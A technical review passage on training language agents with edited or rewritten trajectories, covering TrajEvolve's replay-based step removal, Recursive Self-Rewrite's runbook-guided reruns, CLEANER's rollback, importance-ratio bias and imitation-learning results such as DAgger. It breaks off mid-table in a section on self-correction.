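*TrajEvolve* runs its edited trajectories before training on them. Its main tests use ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. In both, repeating the same actions leads to the same results, so the software can test whether a step was needed. It takes a successful trajectory, removes one step along with any later steps that have become impossible, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the removed step was redundant. The software tests the steps in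 order, leaving out everything it has already found redundant.

This test must start from a successful trajectory. For failed attempts, a small model trained on the test results estimates where the first error occurred. If the agent wrote an invalid command, the software substitutes the closest valid one. If it chose a wrong action, the software keeps the steps before the error and lets the policy continue from there. Every five iterations, two of the eight attempts at each task go through this process. The environment runs the edited versions, and the successful ones go into an additional update.

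The case for editing is that clean trajectories are too rare to wait for. If each of 20 steps has a 20% chance of being redundant, only $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of attempts contain no redundant step. A group of eight attempts then has about a 9% chance of including a clean one. With 40 steps, the group's chance falls to about 0.1%. *TrajEvolve* extends this argument to prove that the number of iterations ordinary reinforcement learning needs to halve the redundancy grows exponentially with the length of the task. However, the proof assumes that the policy becomes less redundant only when a group contains a clean attempt. The exponential growth depends heavily on this assumption, because a reward that penalises redundancy can also favour an attempt with two redundant steps over one with six.

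The policy would rarely produce the edited trajectories itself, even though most of their actions come from it. By the same arithmetic, the policy in this example would produce a clean sequence of 20 steps about once in 87 attempts, and one of 40 steps about once in 7,500.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *TrajEvolve* solved 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 71.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 78.1% and 58.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 95.3% and 82.0%, compared with 87.5% and 65.9%. All scores are averages over three training runs. Some of the gain comes from using the redundancy labels to adjust rewards and advantages. However, removing the edited trajectories lowered performance more than removing the adjustment for single steps. Each training step took about 1.5 times as long as under GRPO, and the paper reports no comparison in which GRPO gets the extra time.

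*TrajEvolve* also checks whether the edited trajectories are too far off-policy. In the updates that use them, only about 1% of tokens had importance ratios outside the clipping range. But the software computes the ratio's denominator from the current policy's probabilities for the edited text, so the ratio starts at 1 however unlikely the policy was to write that text. The low figure shows that the updates were small, which is a good sign for stability, but it is weak evidence of how close the data were to what the policy would write.

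One of *TrajEvolve*'s examples shows a limit of replaying. An agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It opens one drawer, which is empty, and another, which contains a spoon. It then goes to the countertop, finds a knife among 18 other objects, washes it and delivers it. The replay succeeds without the four steps spent on the drawers, so the edited trajectory goes straight to the countertop. But the agent did not know where the knife was, so it was reasonable to search the drawers. *TrajEvolve* never deletes steps that only gather information, such as examining an object, because a replay cannot show whether the agent needed what it learned. This exception doesn't cover opening a drawer, which changes the environment. The policy can learn from the edited trajectory that a countertop is a good first place to look for a knife, but not where to look next if the knife isn't there.

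### A second run with a private runbook

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, have the model solve the task again with notes from its first success, rather than edit the old trajectory. The software then removes the notes from the record. They call the method Recursive Self-Rewrite.

The problem comes from the harness. One model, Qwen-3.8-27B, attempted 2,929 tasks in a computer terminal under three different harnesses. Terminus 2 is a plain loop in which the model writes commands and reads their output. StateM leads the model through explicit stages and checks its progress between them. The third, a retry harness, runs the task's checker whenever the model signals that it has finished. If the check fails, the harness prompts the model to keep working, for up to three hours in total. Of the 14,598 attempts, 2,001 succeeded,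 and together they solved 759 tasks, 34% more than Terminus 2 solved alone. Part of that gain came from the additional attempts, but on a subset of tasks where each harness had the same number of attempts, the three together still solved 23.5% more tasks than the best single harness.

A successful run under one harness can be a poor training example for another. Almost 30% of the commands in the successful StateM runs manage StateM's own stages, and these commands do not exist under Terminus 2, the harness the trained model will use. Li and colleagues therefore recreate the successes from StateM and the retry harness under Terminus 2, using the same model in three roles.

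The model first acts as planner. It reads a successful trajectory, without the messages from the harness, and writes four runbooks. Each runbook describes the required end state, the main milestones, useful checks, ways to recover from problems and common pitfalls, but must not contain the finished solution. The model then acts as critic. It sees only a runbook and the public task description, and rejects runbooks that give away the solution or details of the hidden checker. Finally, the model acts as executor and solves the task four times with each accepted runbook as private guidance, each time in a fresh environment.

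Li and colleagues keep the runs that pass the checker. The model also looks for values in a trajectory that the agent could not have obtained from the task or the environment, since these suggest a leaked answer. The software discards trajectories that contain such values. Finally, it removes the runbook, leaving what looks like an ordinary attempt under Terminus 2.

The executor passed in 86% of 12,893 runs, which gave 11,094 rewritten trajectories. Only 13.7% of attempts in the first round had succeeded, but most attempts were at tasks that the model never solved. If the attempts were spread evenly over the tasks, the 759 solved tasks had about 3,800 attempts, of which a little over half succeeded. By this rough estimate, the runbooks raised the success rate from about half to 86%, so they contained much useful information.

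In one task, the agent had to reconstruct the output of a program that parses Markdown text. In the original 64-turn attempt, the agent tried to generate a parser at turn 26 and used a ready-made one at turn 51. In one successful rewrite, it used the ready-made parser at turn 9 and finished after 32 turns. Even with the runbooks, only 7 of 12 runs passed. On average, two runs shared 19% of their distinct commands if they used the same runbook and 12% if they used different ones. The runbook influenced the commands, but the executor did not simply copy a script.

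In another task, which involved output from a fluid simulation, 7 of 8 runs passed, but the executor still made mistakes in these runs and had to repair them. A second run can be shorter than the first and still show how the agent deals with errors. This is an advantage over CLEANER and the repairs of Gong and colleagues, which both favour records in which the first try works.

### Better trajectories or simply more of them?

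Li and colleagues compare three versions of the model, all tested under Terminus 2. The first has no additional training. The second trained directly on the 2,001 original successes, without the text that the harnesses had inserted. The third trained on the 11,094 rewrites plus the 766 original successes from Terminus 2, which needed no rewriting. The table gives pass@3 in percent, with three attempts per task:

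| Benchmark | Tasks | Untrained | Original successes | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 100 | 39.0 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| Software Terminal 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The model trained on rewrites scored highest on all five benchmarks, but it beat direct training by only three tasks on each of Terminal-Bench 3, Terminal-Bench 4 and Software Terminal 100. On a sixth benchmark, with very long tasks, it earned more partial credit than the others but completed none of the 46 tasks.

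The clearest difference is on Terminal-Bench 2, where direct training made the model worse. Pass@3 fell by only three tasks, which could be chance, but the average success rate of a single attempt also fell, from 51.7% to 43.8%. Training on the rewrites raised it to 70.1%. Li and colleagues inspected three trajectories from the directly trained model and found that it kept repeating the same actions without making progress. They suspect that it had learned from very long attempts that depended on the retry harness to keep the model going.

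Their figures make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Successful attempts under the retry harness had a median of 18 turns, and the harness had rejected an earlier result in only 4.5% of them, or about 27 trajectories. Habits from StateM, which supplied 636 of the 2,001 successes, could also have contributed.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from rewriting. The third model had almost six times as many training examples as the second. The rewrites also cover 975 tasks, although StateM and the retry harness together had solved only 630, and all three harnesses together had solved 759. Li and colleagues do not explain where the additional tasks came from. They also did not train a model on a random sample of 2,001 rewrites, which would have separated the effect of rewriting from that of the larger dataset.

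Another useful comparison would be a model trained on about 11,000 ordinary successes under Terminus 2. The untrained model already solves many of these tasks some of the time, so repeated sampling would also produce successes in the right format, without hidden guidance. Sampling would supply fewer examples of the hardest tasks, where the runbooks may help most.

Still, the amount of data probably does not explain the whole gain. Training on the original successes lowered the average on Terminal-Bench 2, so more examples of the same kind seem unlikely to have raised it by 18 points. A better harness alone also did not match training on the rewrites. In single runs on this benchmark, the untrained model solved 58.4% of tasks under StateM and 55.1% under the retry harness, while the trained model averaged 70.1% under the plain harness.

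### What running the trajectory again secures

As with the replays in *EvoIn*, running an edited trajectory makes its observations real, so the record contains no invented search results or impossible steps. The reward also comes from the same trajectory that the model trains on. In Recursive Self-Rewrite, the agent writes all of its reasoning during the new run, so the reasoning cannot refer to deleted steps.

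But running the trajectory does not show whether the agent would have chosen these actions without help. With $h$ for the visible history and $g$ for the runbook, the executor chooses its action $a$ from $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$, while training raises $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$. A model that can't see the runbook can at best learn the average of the guided choices:

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \sum_g p(g \mid h)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$$

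Here $p(g \mid h)$ is the share of training examples with history $h$ in which the executor had runbook $g$.

Suppose two kinds of task look the same at the start, but a ready-made parser works in one while the agent has to build its own in the other. The executor can look up the right choice in the runbook, so it is correct every time. The trained model doesn't have the runbook, so if both kinds are equally common, it will choose correctly half the time. It will also have seen few examples of an agent finding out which parser works, because the executor seldom needed to. If the task description or an early command reveals the difference, the model can learn to make the right choice without the runbook, which has then only helped to find good examples. The knife example works the same way, except that the hidden guidance is what the agent saw in the steps that were later deleted.

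The filter for leaked values covers only part of this problem. It can catch a number or file path that the agent had no way of knowing, but it misses a choice between two parsers visible in the environment, even if the agent made that choice only because of the runbook. Comparing the probability of each action with and without the runbook could help find such choices. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 11,094 trajectories depend on advice that the trained model will not have.

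## What rewriting does to the reinforcement learning update

A policy-gradient update assumes that the policy wrote each action in the context where the update trains it, and that each history appears in the batch about as often as the policy reaches it. A rollback breaks both assumptions. The agent wrote the corrected script after a traceback, but the update treats the script as a reply to a history with no traceback, which is an action mismatch. Clean histories also fill much more of the batch than they would if the policy worked without the rollback. This is a prefix mismatch, where an action's prefix is everything that comes before it. Xu and colleagues write their objective as an average over trajectories drawn from $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, and each mismatch means that an edited trajectory doesn't fit that description.

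### A reply to a traceback, trained as a reply to the question

Suppose an agent has just reasoned that it can turn $2^{100}$ into a string and sum the characters. At this point it writes the correct script, with the conversion to integers, only 1% of the time. After a crash, a traceback and some new reasoning, it writes that script 60% of the time. Let $c$ be the script, treated for now as a single action, $s$ the clean history up to and including the old reasoning, and $e$ the history that contains the crash:

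$$\pi(c \mid s) = 0.01, \qquad \pi(c \mid e) = 0.6$$

The policy gradient at $s$ is an average over the scripts that the policy writes at $s$:

$$g(s) = \sum_{c} \pi_\theta(c \mid s)\, A(s,c)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid s)$$

If the samples come from $e$ instead, this script turns up 60 times too often. Importance sampling compensates with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(c \mid s)}{\pi(c \mid e)} = \frac{0.01}{0.6} \approx 0.0167$$

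Since $0.6 \times 0.0167 = 0.01$, the script then contributes as much on average as it would if the policy had written it at $s$.

The clipped objective treats this ratio differently depending on the sign of the advantage. Xu and colleagues clip at 0.8 and 1.28. With an advantage of +1, the objective takes the smaller of 0.0167 and 0.8, so the update is only 0.0167 times the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(c \mid s)$. With an advantage of −1, it takes the smaller of −0.0167 and −0.8, which is the constant −0.8, so the gradient is zero. The clip is meant to stop updates once they have lowered a script's probability by a fifth, but here it applies before any update has happened, because the ratio starts at 0.0167.

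Research on training with hints has the same problem, because the model writes a response with a hint in its prompt and must later do without it. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) applies an importance weight to avoid biasing the gradient. *Beacon* (2026), which trains agents to reason about images, computes the denominator of the importance ratio with the hint in the prompt and the numerator without it. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) also uses the prompt that produced the response in the denominator. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs no such ratio, because it keeps the hint in the prompt during the update. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to train on the corrected script where the agent wrote it, after the traceback, as in an unedited trajectory.

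### Recomputing the old probability

CLEANER instead recomputes the script's log-probability under the edited history, so the denominator of the ratio is 0.01 rather than 0.6. The numerator is also 0.01 at the first gradient step, so the ratio starts at 1.

The update is now 60 times as large as the importance-weighted one when the advantage is positive, and it goes from zero to full size when the advantage is negative. It equals the advantage times the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(c \mid s)$, which is the supervised fine-tuning gradient weighted by the advantage. The policy therefore learns to imitate the script if the attempt scored above its group's average and to avoid it if the attempt scored below.

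This derivation is based on the paper's description of the method. The paper doesn't mention a weight to compensate for the change of context, even in its list of training settings, but the released training code could still apply one.

CLEANER runs on verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning whose documentation makes the missing factor easy to identify. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, distinguishes three policies. The rollout policy produced the data, the old policy is the fixed point from which clipping measures the size of the update, and the current policy is the one that training changes. The full objective has a separate factor for each gap:

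$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}} \cdot \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}A,\ \text{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)A\right)$$

Recomputing the log-probability gives a sensible $\pi_{\text{old}}$, since clipping should depend on how far the script's probability has moved in the context where the update trains it. But the first factor is still needed, and here it equals 0.0167. Li lists omitting this factor, which assumes that the old policy produced the data, as a common implementation mistake. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* splits the ratio similarly, with one factor for the discrepancy between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it, and another for the staleness of the policy that generated the data.

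Li is mainly concerned with smaller gaps, such as rounding differences between the two pieces of software. Numerical inconsistencies also made Xu and colleagues' training severely unstable until they switched rollouts to FP16, a 16-bit number format. Removing a traceback from the history can change a probability far more than rounding does.

There is one more convention for text that the policy did not write in the training context. *ADHint* (2025) copies the beginning of another model's solution into the response and sets the old probability of the copied tokens to 1. The table compares the four choices for the script in the example. The last two columns give the update as a multiple of the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(c \mid s)$:

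| Denominator of the clipped ratio | Ratio at the start | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, the probability after the traceback | 0.0167 | +0.0167 | 0 |
| 0.01, recomputed under the clean history | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.01, with Li's additional factor | 1 | +0.0167 | −0.0167 |
| 1, the convention in *ADHint* | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |

The second row is CLEANER, whose clip still limits the step. Once the script's probability at $s$ has risen by 28%, from 0.01 to 0.0128, the objective stops raising it until the next batch.

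The gap can be much wider when the software also replaces the reasoning. The new reasoning, which responds to the missing error, may be hundreds of tokens long. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less probable without the traceback, the ratio for the passage is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. Xu and colleagues mention recomputing the probability only for the script, but they presumably recompute it for the reasoning too.

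### Clean histories become too common

Prefix mismatch remains even if every action has the right ratio. Suppose the agent's first script runs with probability 0.2, and each of up to three retries runs with probability 0.7. An edited record lacks a clean working step only if the first script and all three retries crash, so the share of edited records that contain one is

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.3^3 = 0.978$$

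On its own, the policy produces a clean, working step on its first attempt only 20% of the time. The rewritten batch contains almost five times as many histories with a clean first attempt as the policy would produce, and the share of histories with a crash falls from 80% to about 2%.

The distortion grows with each tool call. If an attempt needs three calls like this one, the policy produces an entirely clean history in 0.8% of its attempts, but 94% of the edited records are entirely clean.

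The ratio starts at 1 for every token the agent writes after a rollback, because the policy wrote that token from the edited history. The clipped objective therefore shows no problem, even though nearly all of the update trains the policy on what to do after code that worked the first time.

The numbers in this example are deliberately extreme. Xu and colleagues' struggling baseline averaged 0.6 failed calls per trajectory when they switched it to CLEANER, so at least 40% of its trajectories must have been free of failures. The rollback could therefore have made clean trajectories at most 2.5 times as common overall, although the increase could have been much larger on hard questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they left 30% of trajectories unedited. Doing the same in the example would lower the share of clean first steps from 98% to 74%, still well above 20%.

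### The group average rises too

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, and the rollback raises that average. Suppose the agent answers correctly 90% of the time after a clean working step and 60% of the time after a crash that stays in its history. If the rollback fails because all three retries crash, suppose it never answers correctly. Without the rollback, the average success rate is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6$, or 66%. With it, the rate is $0.978 \times 0.9$, or 88%. In a large group, the advantages are then:

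| | Without rollback | With rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 66% | 88% |
| Advantage of a correct attempt | +0.72 | +0.37 |
| Advantage of an incorrect attempt | −1.39 | −2.72 |
| Average advantage after a clean working step | +0.51 | +0.06 |

The last row matters most. In ordinary training, an attempt whose first script runs scores above its group's mean on average, which teaches the policy to write code that runs. The rollback makes almost every attempt look clean, so a clean step no longer distinguishes one attempt from another. If the rollback never failed, the average advantage of a clean step would be exactly zero.

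This qualifies the factor of 60, which applies to a single record. If each retry produces this script with probability 0.6, the script ends up in the clean position in 68% of edited records, counting the first try and every retry, compared with 1% of the policy's own attempts. But each appearance now gets about an eighth of the advantage it would get in an unedited group, so the average push towards the script is only about eight times as large. Supervised fine-tuning would imitate every copy at full strength, whereas here the copies that end in wrong answers cancel most of the effect of those that end in right ones. The exact figure depends on the invented success rates, but whenever the rollback makes the group more uniform, the smaller advantage per appearance counteracts the script's higher frequency.

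The reasoning before the crash is affected in the same way. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to code that crashes 80% of the time, and another to code that crashes 10% of the time. Without the rollback, the agent reaches the right answer in 66% of attempts with the first and 87% with the second. With the rollback, the rates are 88% and 90%. The policy wrote both passages itself, in the right context, so their ratios are 1. But their rewards reflect how well the policy does with the software's help, so the incentive to reason in a way that avoids crashes shrinks from 21 percentage points to less than 2.

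Subtracting a group average from every reward normally reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update, because the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the scripts that the policy itself writes at $s$. Over scripts sampled at $e$, the gradient generally does not average to zero, so the baseline also affects the direction. A baseline raised by the rollback is therefore another source of bias.

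### Why token ratios leave the histories alone

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, derive what a complete correction requires. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the data, $\pi$ the policy to improve, $a_t$ the token at position $t$, $s_t$ the history before it, and $d(s_t)$ the probability of reaching that history. The exact gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\mu}(s_t)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\, A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

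The second fraction is the token ratio, and GRPO uses only that. The first fraction corrects for how often each history occurs. A model that writes text one token at a time reaches a history by writing every token in it, so the first fraction equals the product of all the earlier token ratios. Interpreter output doesn't change this product because, as Li shows, its probability given the history is the same under both policies and cancels.

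GRPO's token-level ratio doesn't account for how unlikely the policy was to reach the history before each token. In the digit question, the crashed script and its correction both begin with `print(sum(`, and then the crashed script continues with `str` and the correction with `int`. Suppose `int` has a probability of 0.6 with the traceback in context and 0.01 without it, while every other token in the correction is equally likely in both contexts. A token-level ratio multiplies the update on `int` by 0.0167 and leaves every other token at full weight. The exact correction also applies 0.0167 to every token after `int`, up to the end of the attempt, because the policy would seldom have reached those histories. The trajectories in CLEANER's training data average about 7,000 tokens, so even a correctly computed token-level ratio might fix one token and leave thousands after it with 60 times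 too much weight.

For this reason, even an accurate token-level ratio gives a biased estimate of the gradient. Li puts the bias on the order of $T^2\Delta$, where $T$ is the length of the sequence and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two policies at any token, so doubling the length can quadruple the bias.

### The exact ratio and its variance

The obvious remedy is to multiply all the token ratios together, but small discrepancies then compound, as Han and Hu warned. Cai and colleagues calculate how fast. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the product over $t$ tokens has a mean of 1 and a variance of

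$$\text{Var} = e^{t\sigma^2} - 1$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$, a typical token ratio is within about 5% of 1. The variance of the product of these ratios is 1.7 after 400 tokens, which is manageable. After 7,000 tokens it is about 40 million, which is too large to average out with any practical number of trajectories.

Cai and colleagues replace the product of the token ratios $\rho_i$ with their geometric mean, $\left(\prod_{i=1}^{t} \rho_i\right)^{1/t}$. The variance of this mean shrinks as the trajectory gets longer. Because the mean stays closer to 1 later in a trajectory, they narrow the clipping range in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

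They tested the variants by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,000 tokens. The exact product made training highly unstable, and removing samples with extreme ratios did not prevent a collapse. Training with the geometric mean remained stable, and the resulting model averaged 41.0% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 27.7% for GRPO and 35.1% for GSPO, which applies one averaged ratio to the whole response. However, RIPO, which uses only token-level ratios, reached 40.5%, so the improvement over GRPO doesn't show that the histories were the main problem.

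The geometric mean would also have little effect on a rewritten trajectory. It suits many small differences that accumulate as the policy changes during training, whereas an edit creates one very large difference. If a single token has a ratio of 1/60 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 0.96 after 100 tokens and 0.996 after 1,000, so the later tokens would keep almost their full weight.

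Rewriting also makes the exact denominator hard to compute. The denominator is the probability that the whole procedure produces a given record, and many different crashes can lead to the same clean record. The software has data only on the crash that happened, so it would have to estimate how likely the agent was to reach the same correction after each of the others.

### Why the biased step can still help

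An unbiased update would lose most of the rollback's intended benefit. If the policy writes the correct script at $s$ once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no example of it. The rollback supplies many examples, but the exact ratio reduces the weight of each one, so together they count only as much as the rare examples the policy would have found by itself. A developer who wants to learn faster than the policy explores has to give these examples more weight than the policy gradient would.

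The off-policy derivation by Yao and colleagues offers a way to justify this. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the best policy multiplies the old probability of each response $y$ by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. It follows that any two responses to the same prompt $x$ must satisfy

$$R_1 - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)} = R_2 - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

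This condition holds for every pair of responses, wherever they came from. Yao and colleagues define a loss as the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all pairs in a group. At the start of training on the group, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the logarithms are zero. The first gradient step is therefore proportional to the sum of $(R_i - \bar{R})\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, where $\bar{R}$ is the group average. GRPO's first step is the same, except that it also divides by the standard deviation.

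In this derivation, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy's probability of the response in the context where the update trains it, which is the number CLEANER recomputes. Omitting the factor that Li's account seems to require is therefore not an error here. The edited record is one more response to compare with the others, and the condition requires only that responses with higher rewards gain probability relative to those with lower rewards.

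Experiments by Yao and colleagues also suggest that the ratio matters less than clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with data from older versions of the policy. In one setting, they updated the model that generated the data only once every 20 batches. GRPO and a version that did not multiply by the ratio performed almost identically, while a version without clipping collapsed. But older versions of the policy usually give a token a similar probability to the current one, so leaving out the ratio changes little in these runs. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test synthesised experience or expert demonstrations, so their results are weak evidence about leaving out a ratio as small as 1/60.

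A stronger reason to imitate a correction is that it has been checked. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) has a model attempt problems with and without hints. In its simplest setting, it accepts a hinted response only if the response scores higher than every unhinted attempt at the same problem. CLEANER's check is weaker because it doesn't compare the correction with what the agent would have achieved without the edit.

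The bias also shrinks as the agent improves. Once the first script runs 90% of the time, a clean working step appears in 99.7% of edited records and 90% of the policy's own attempts, so clean histories are only 1.1 times too common. The bias is largest early in training, when examples the policy rarely produces would help the policy most, and it stays large on problems where the agent keeps crashing.

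### When the correction is a bad thing to copy

A small importance ratio can have two causes. The policy may not yet have learned something that it could learn, such as that Python's `sum` cannot add characters. Imitating the correction teaches it this fact, which also applies to later problems. Or the correction may depend on information that only the error revealed, much as the choice of parser depended on the runbook. Suppose an agent tries to read a column called `date`, gets an error message that lists the available columns, and switches to `dt`. Training the policy to choose `dt` without having seen the error teaches it to guess column names. The ratio could be 1/60 in both cases, so the developer can't use it to distinguish them.

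Another problem arises when an attempt fails for an unrelated reason after a rollback, as attempt 4 would with its miscopied answer. The update then lowers the probability of the correct script at $s$. With the usual softmax output, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, the alternatives gain roughly in proportion to how likely they already are. If the crashing script is the most likely reply at $s$, it gains the most. The denominator of 0.6 would have prevented this, because the clipped objective then gives a gradient of zero. A developer could get the same protection by leaving corrected steps out of the update whenever the advantage is negative. Xu and colleagues do not report trying this.

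A correction can also be good enough to imitate and still crowd out a better one. In the three-action case that Yao and colleagues give, the rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. The data contain the actions in proportions of 30%, 60% and 10%, so the average reward is 0.58. The expected push on each action is its share of the data times the difference between its reward and this average:

| Reward | Share of the data | Reward minus average | Push |
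|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.174 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.22 | +0.132 |
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.42 | +0.042 |

The second-best action gains about three times as fast as the best, and if the proportions never change, the policy settles on it. On-policy data would prevent this because, as the second-best action became more common, the average reward would approach 0.8 and that action's advantage would fall towards zero, while the best action would keep an advantage of about 0.2.

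For a coding agent, the second action could be a quick patch that an error message suggests, and the third a different method that the agent rarely tries after a crash. The rollback keeps supplying the patch as long as first scripts crash, however the policy now ranks the two methods at $s$. CLEANER collects new attempts for every batch, so its proportions are not fixed as they are in the example. But they depend partly on what the agent writes after an error, which an update to its behaviour at $s$ changes only indirectly.

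## Recovering from errors after training on clean histories

An agent trained with the rollback still makes mistakes in use. No software hides them at that point, so the agent has to continue from histories containing errors, which were rare in its edited training data. It may still recover, because language models learn about tracebacks in pretraining and the models of Xu and colleagues were also fine-tuned on examples of recovery. But the skill could fade without further practice. Researchers in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert, studied this problem long before language agents existed.

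### How small errors compound

In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a policy learns only from an expert's demonstrations, so it sees only the histories that the expert reaches. Suppose it chooses a wrong action in such histories with probability $\varepsilon$. One wrong action can lead to a history that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes become more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

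$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The policy has about $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data from the learner's own attempts. The current policy acts, the expert says what it would have done in each history the policy reached, and the next policy trains on all the answers collected so far. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor policy would otherwise wander into situations that a better one never meets. If the final policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the histories it reaches by itself, then

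$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the first bound allows at most $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$ extra wrong steps, or half of all steps. The second allows at most $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ if $u = 1$. If every action after the first mistake were also wrong, the policy would make a mistake in $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%, of attempts and average about 11 wrong steps per attempt. If its mistakes stayed isolated, it would average 0.5.

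The improvement depends on $u$. A crashed script usually changes nothing, so an expert could write a better one and $u$ is small. If the agent has overwritten the only copy of a file, even an expert may be unable to finish the task. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, so the second bound is also 25. The comparison also assumes the same $\varepsilon$ for both policies, although a learner's untidy histories may be harder to learn from than an expert's.

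### Where language agents differ

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound covers the worst case, in which the policy has no information about what to do after a mistake. A language model can use its general knowledge, and an error message indicates that something went wrong. CLEANER also trains on the agent's own text and a reward, not on an expert's demonstrations.

Even for cloning, the bound can be too pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for language models. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, it shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$

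$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the whole trajectories of the clone and those of the expert, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. With enough demonstrations, the clone rarely leaves the expert's path, even on a long task. However, this result doesn't cover an expert that samples its actions at random, as language models usually do.

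DAgger is also harder to apply to language agents. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that DAgger needs an expert who can judge each action immediately and reliably. It may not be clear whether an agent's search query was useful until many turns later, and a larger model acting as the expert also makes mistakes.

Coding agents drift away from the histories they trained on. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared two models trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories with Claude itself. They ran the models repeatedly on ten programming problems and turned each history into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The distance between the trained models' histories and Claude's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply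 until turn 30 and then kept growing.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether DAgger helps. At each turn, either the student or a larger teacher model is chosen at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns falls as training proceeds. The student always trains on what the teacher would have done. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of tasks after DAgger training, compared with 22.9% after fine-tuning on the teacher's successful trajectories. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

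Part of this gain may come from the teacher's help during the attempts. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and the teacher supervises its tokens, so all the training histories are ones the student reached. Yet the smaller student scored 23.4% with this method, barely more than with cloning. Li, Qiang and colleagues explain that a weak student's early attempts often fail before they reach any history worth learning from.

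Some failures have other causes. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) applied DAgger to two tasks on which a cloned model had scored 0%, and both stayed at 0%. It concludes that the tasks were too hard for the model, although 50 corrected attempts per task may also have been too few.

### Practice on the wrong mistakes

An agent can practise correcting errors without learning to correct its own. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, then check its solution and rewrite it if necessary. They gave the model no hint about whether its first answer was right.

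They fine-tuned it on two kinds of correction. STaR uses records in which the model had turned its own wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a correct answer that the model gave to the same problem on another occasion. Each method also has an extended version, with added examples in which both answers are correct. The table gives percentages of all problems:

| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Change | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
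|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
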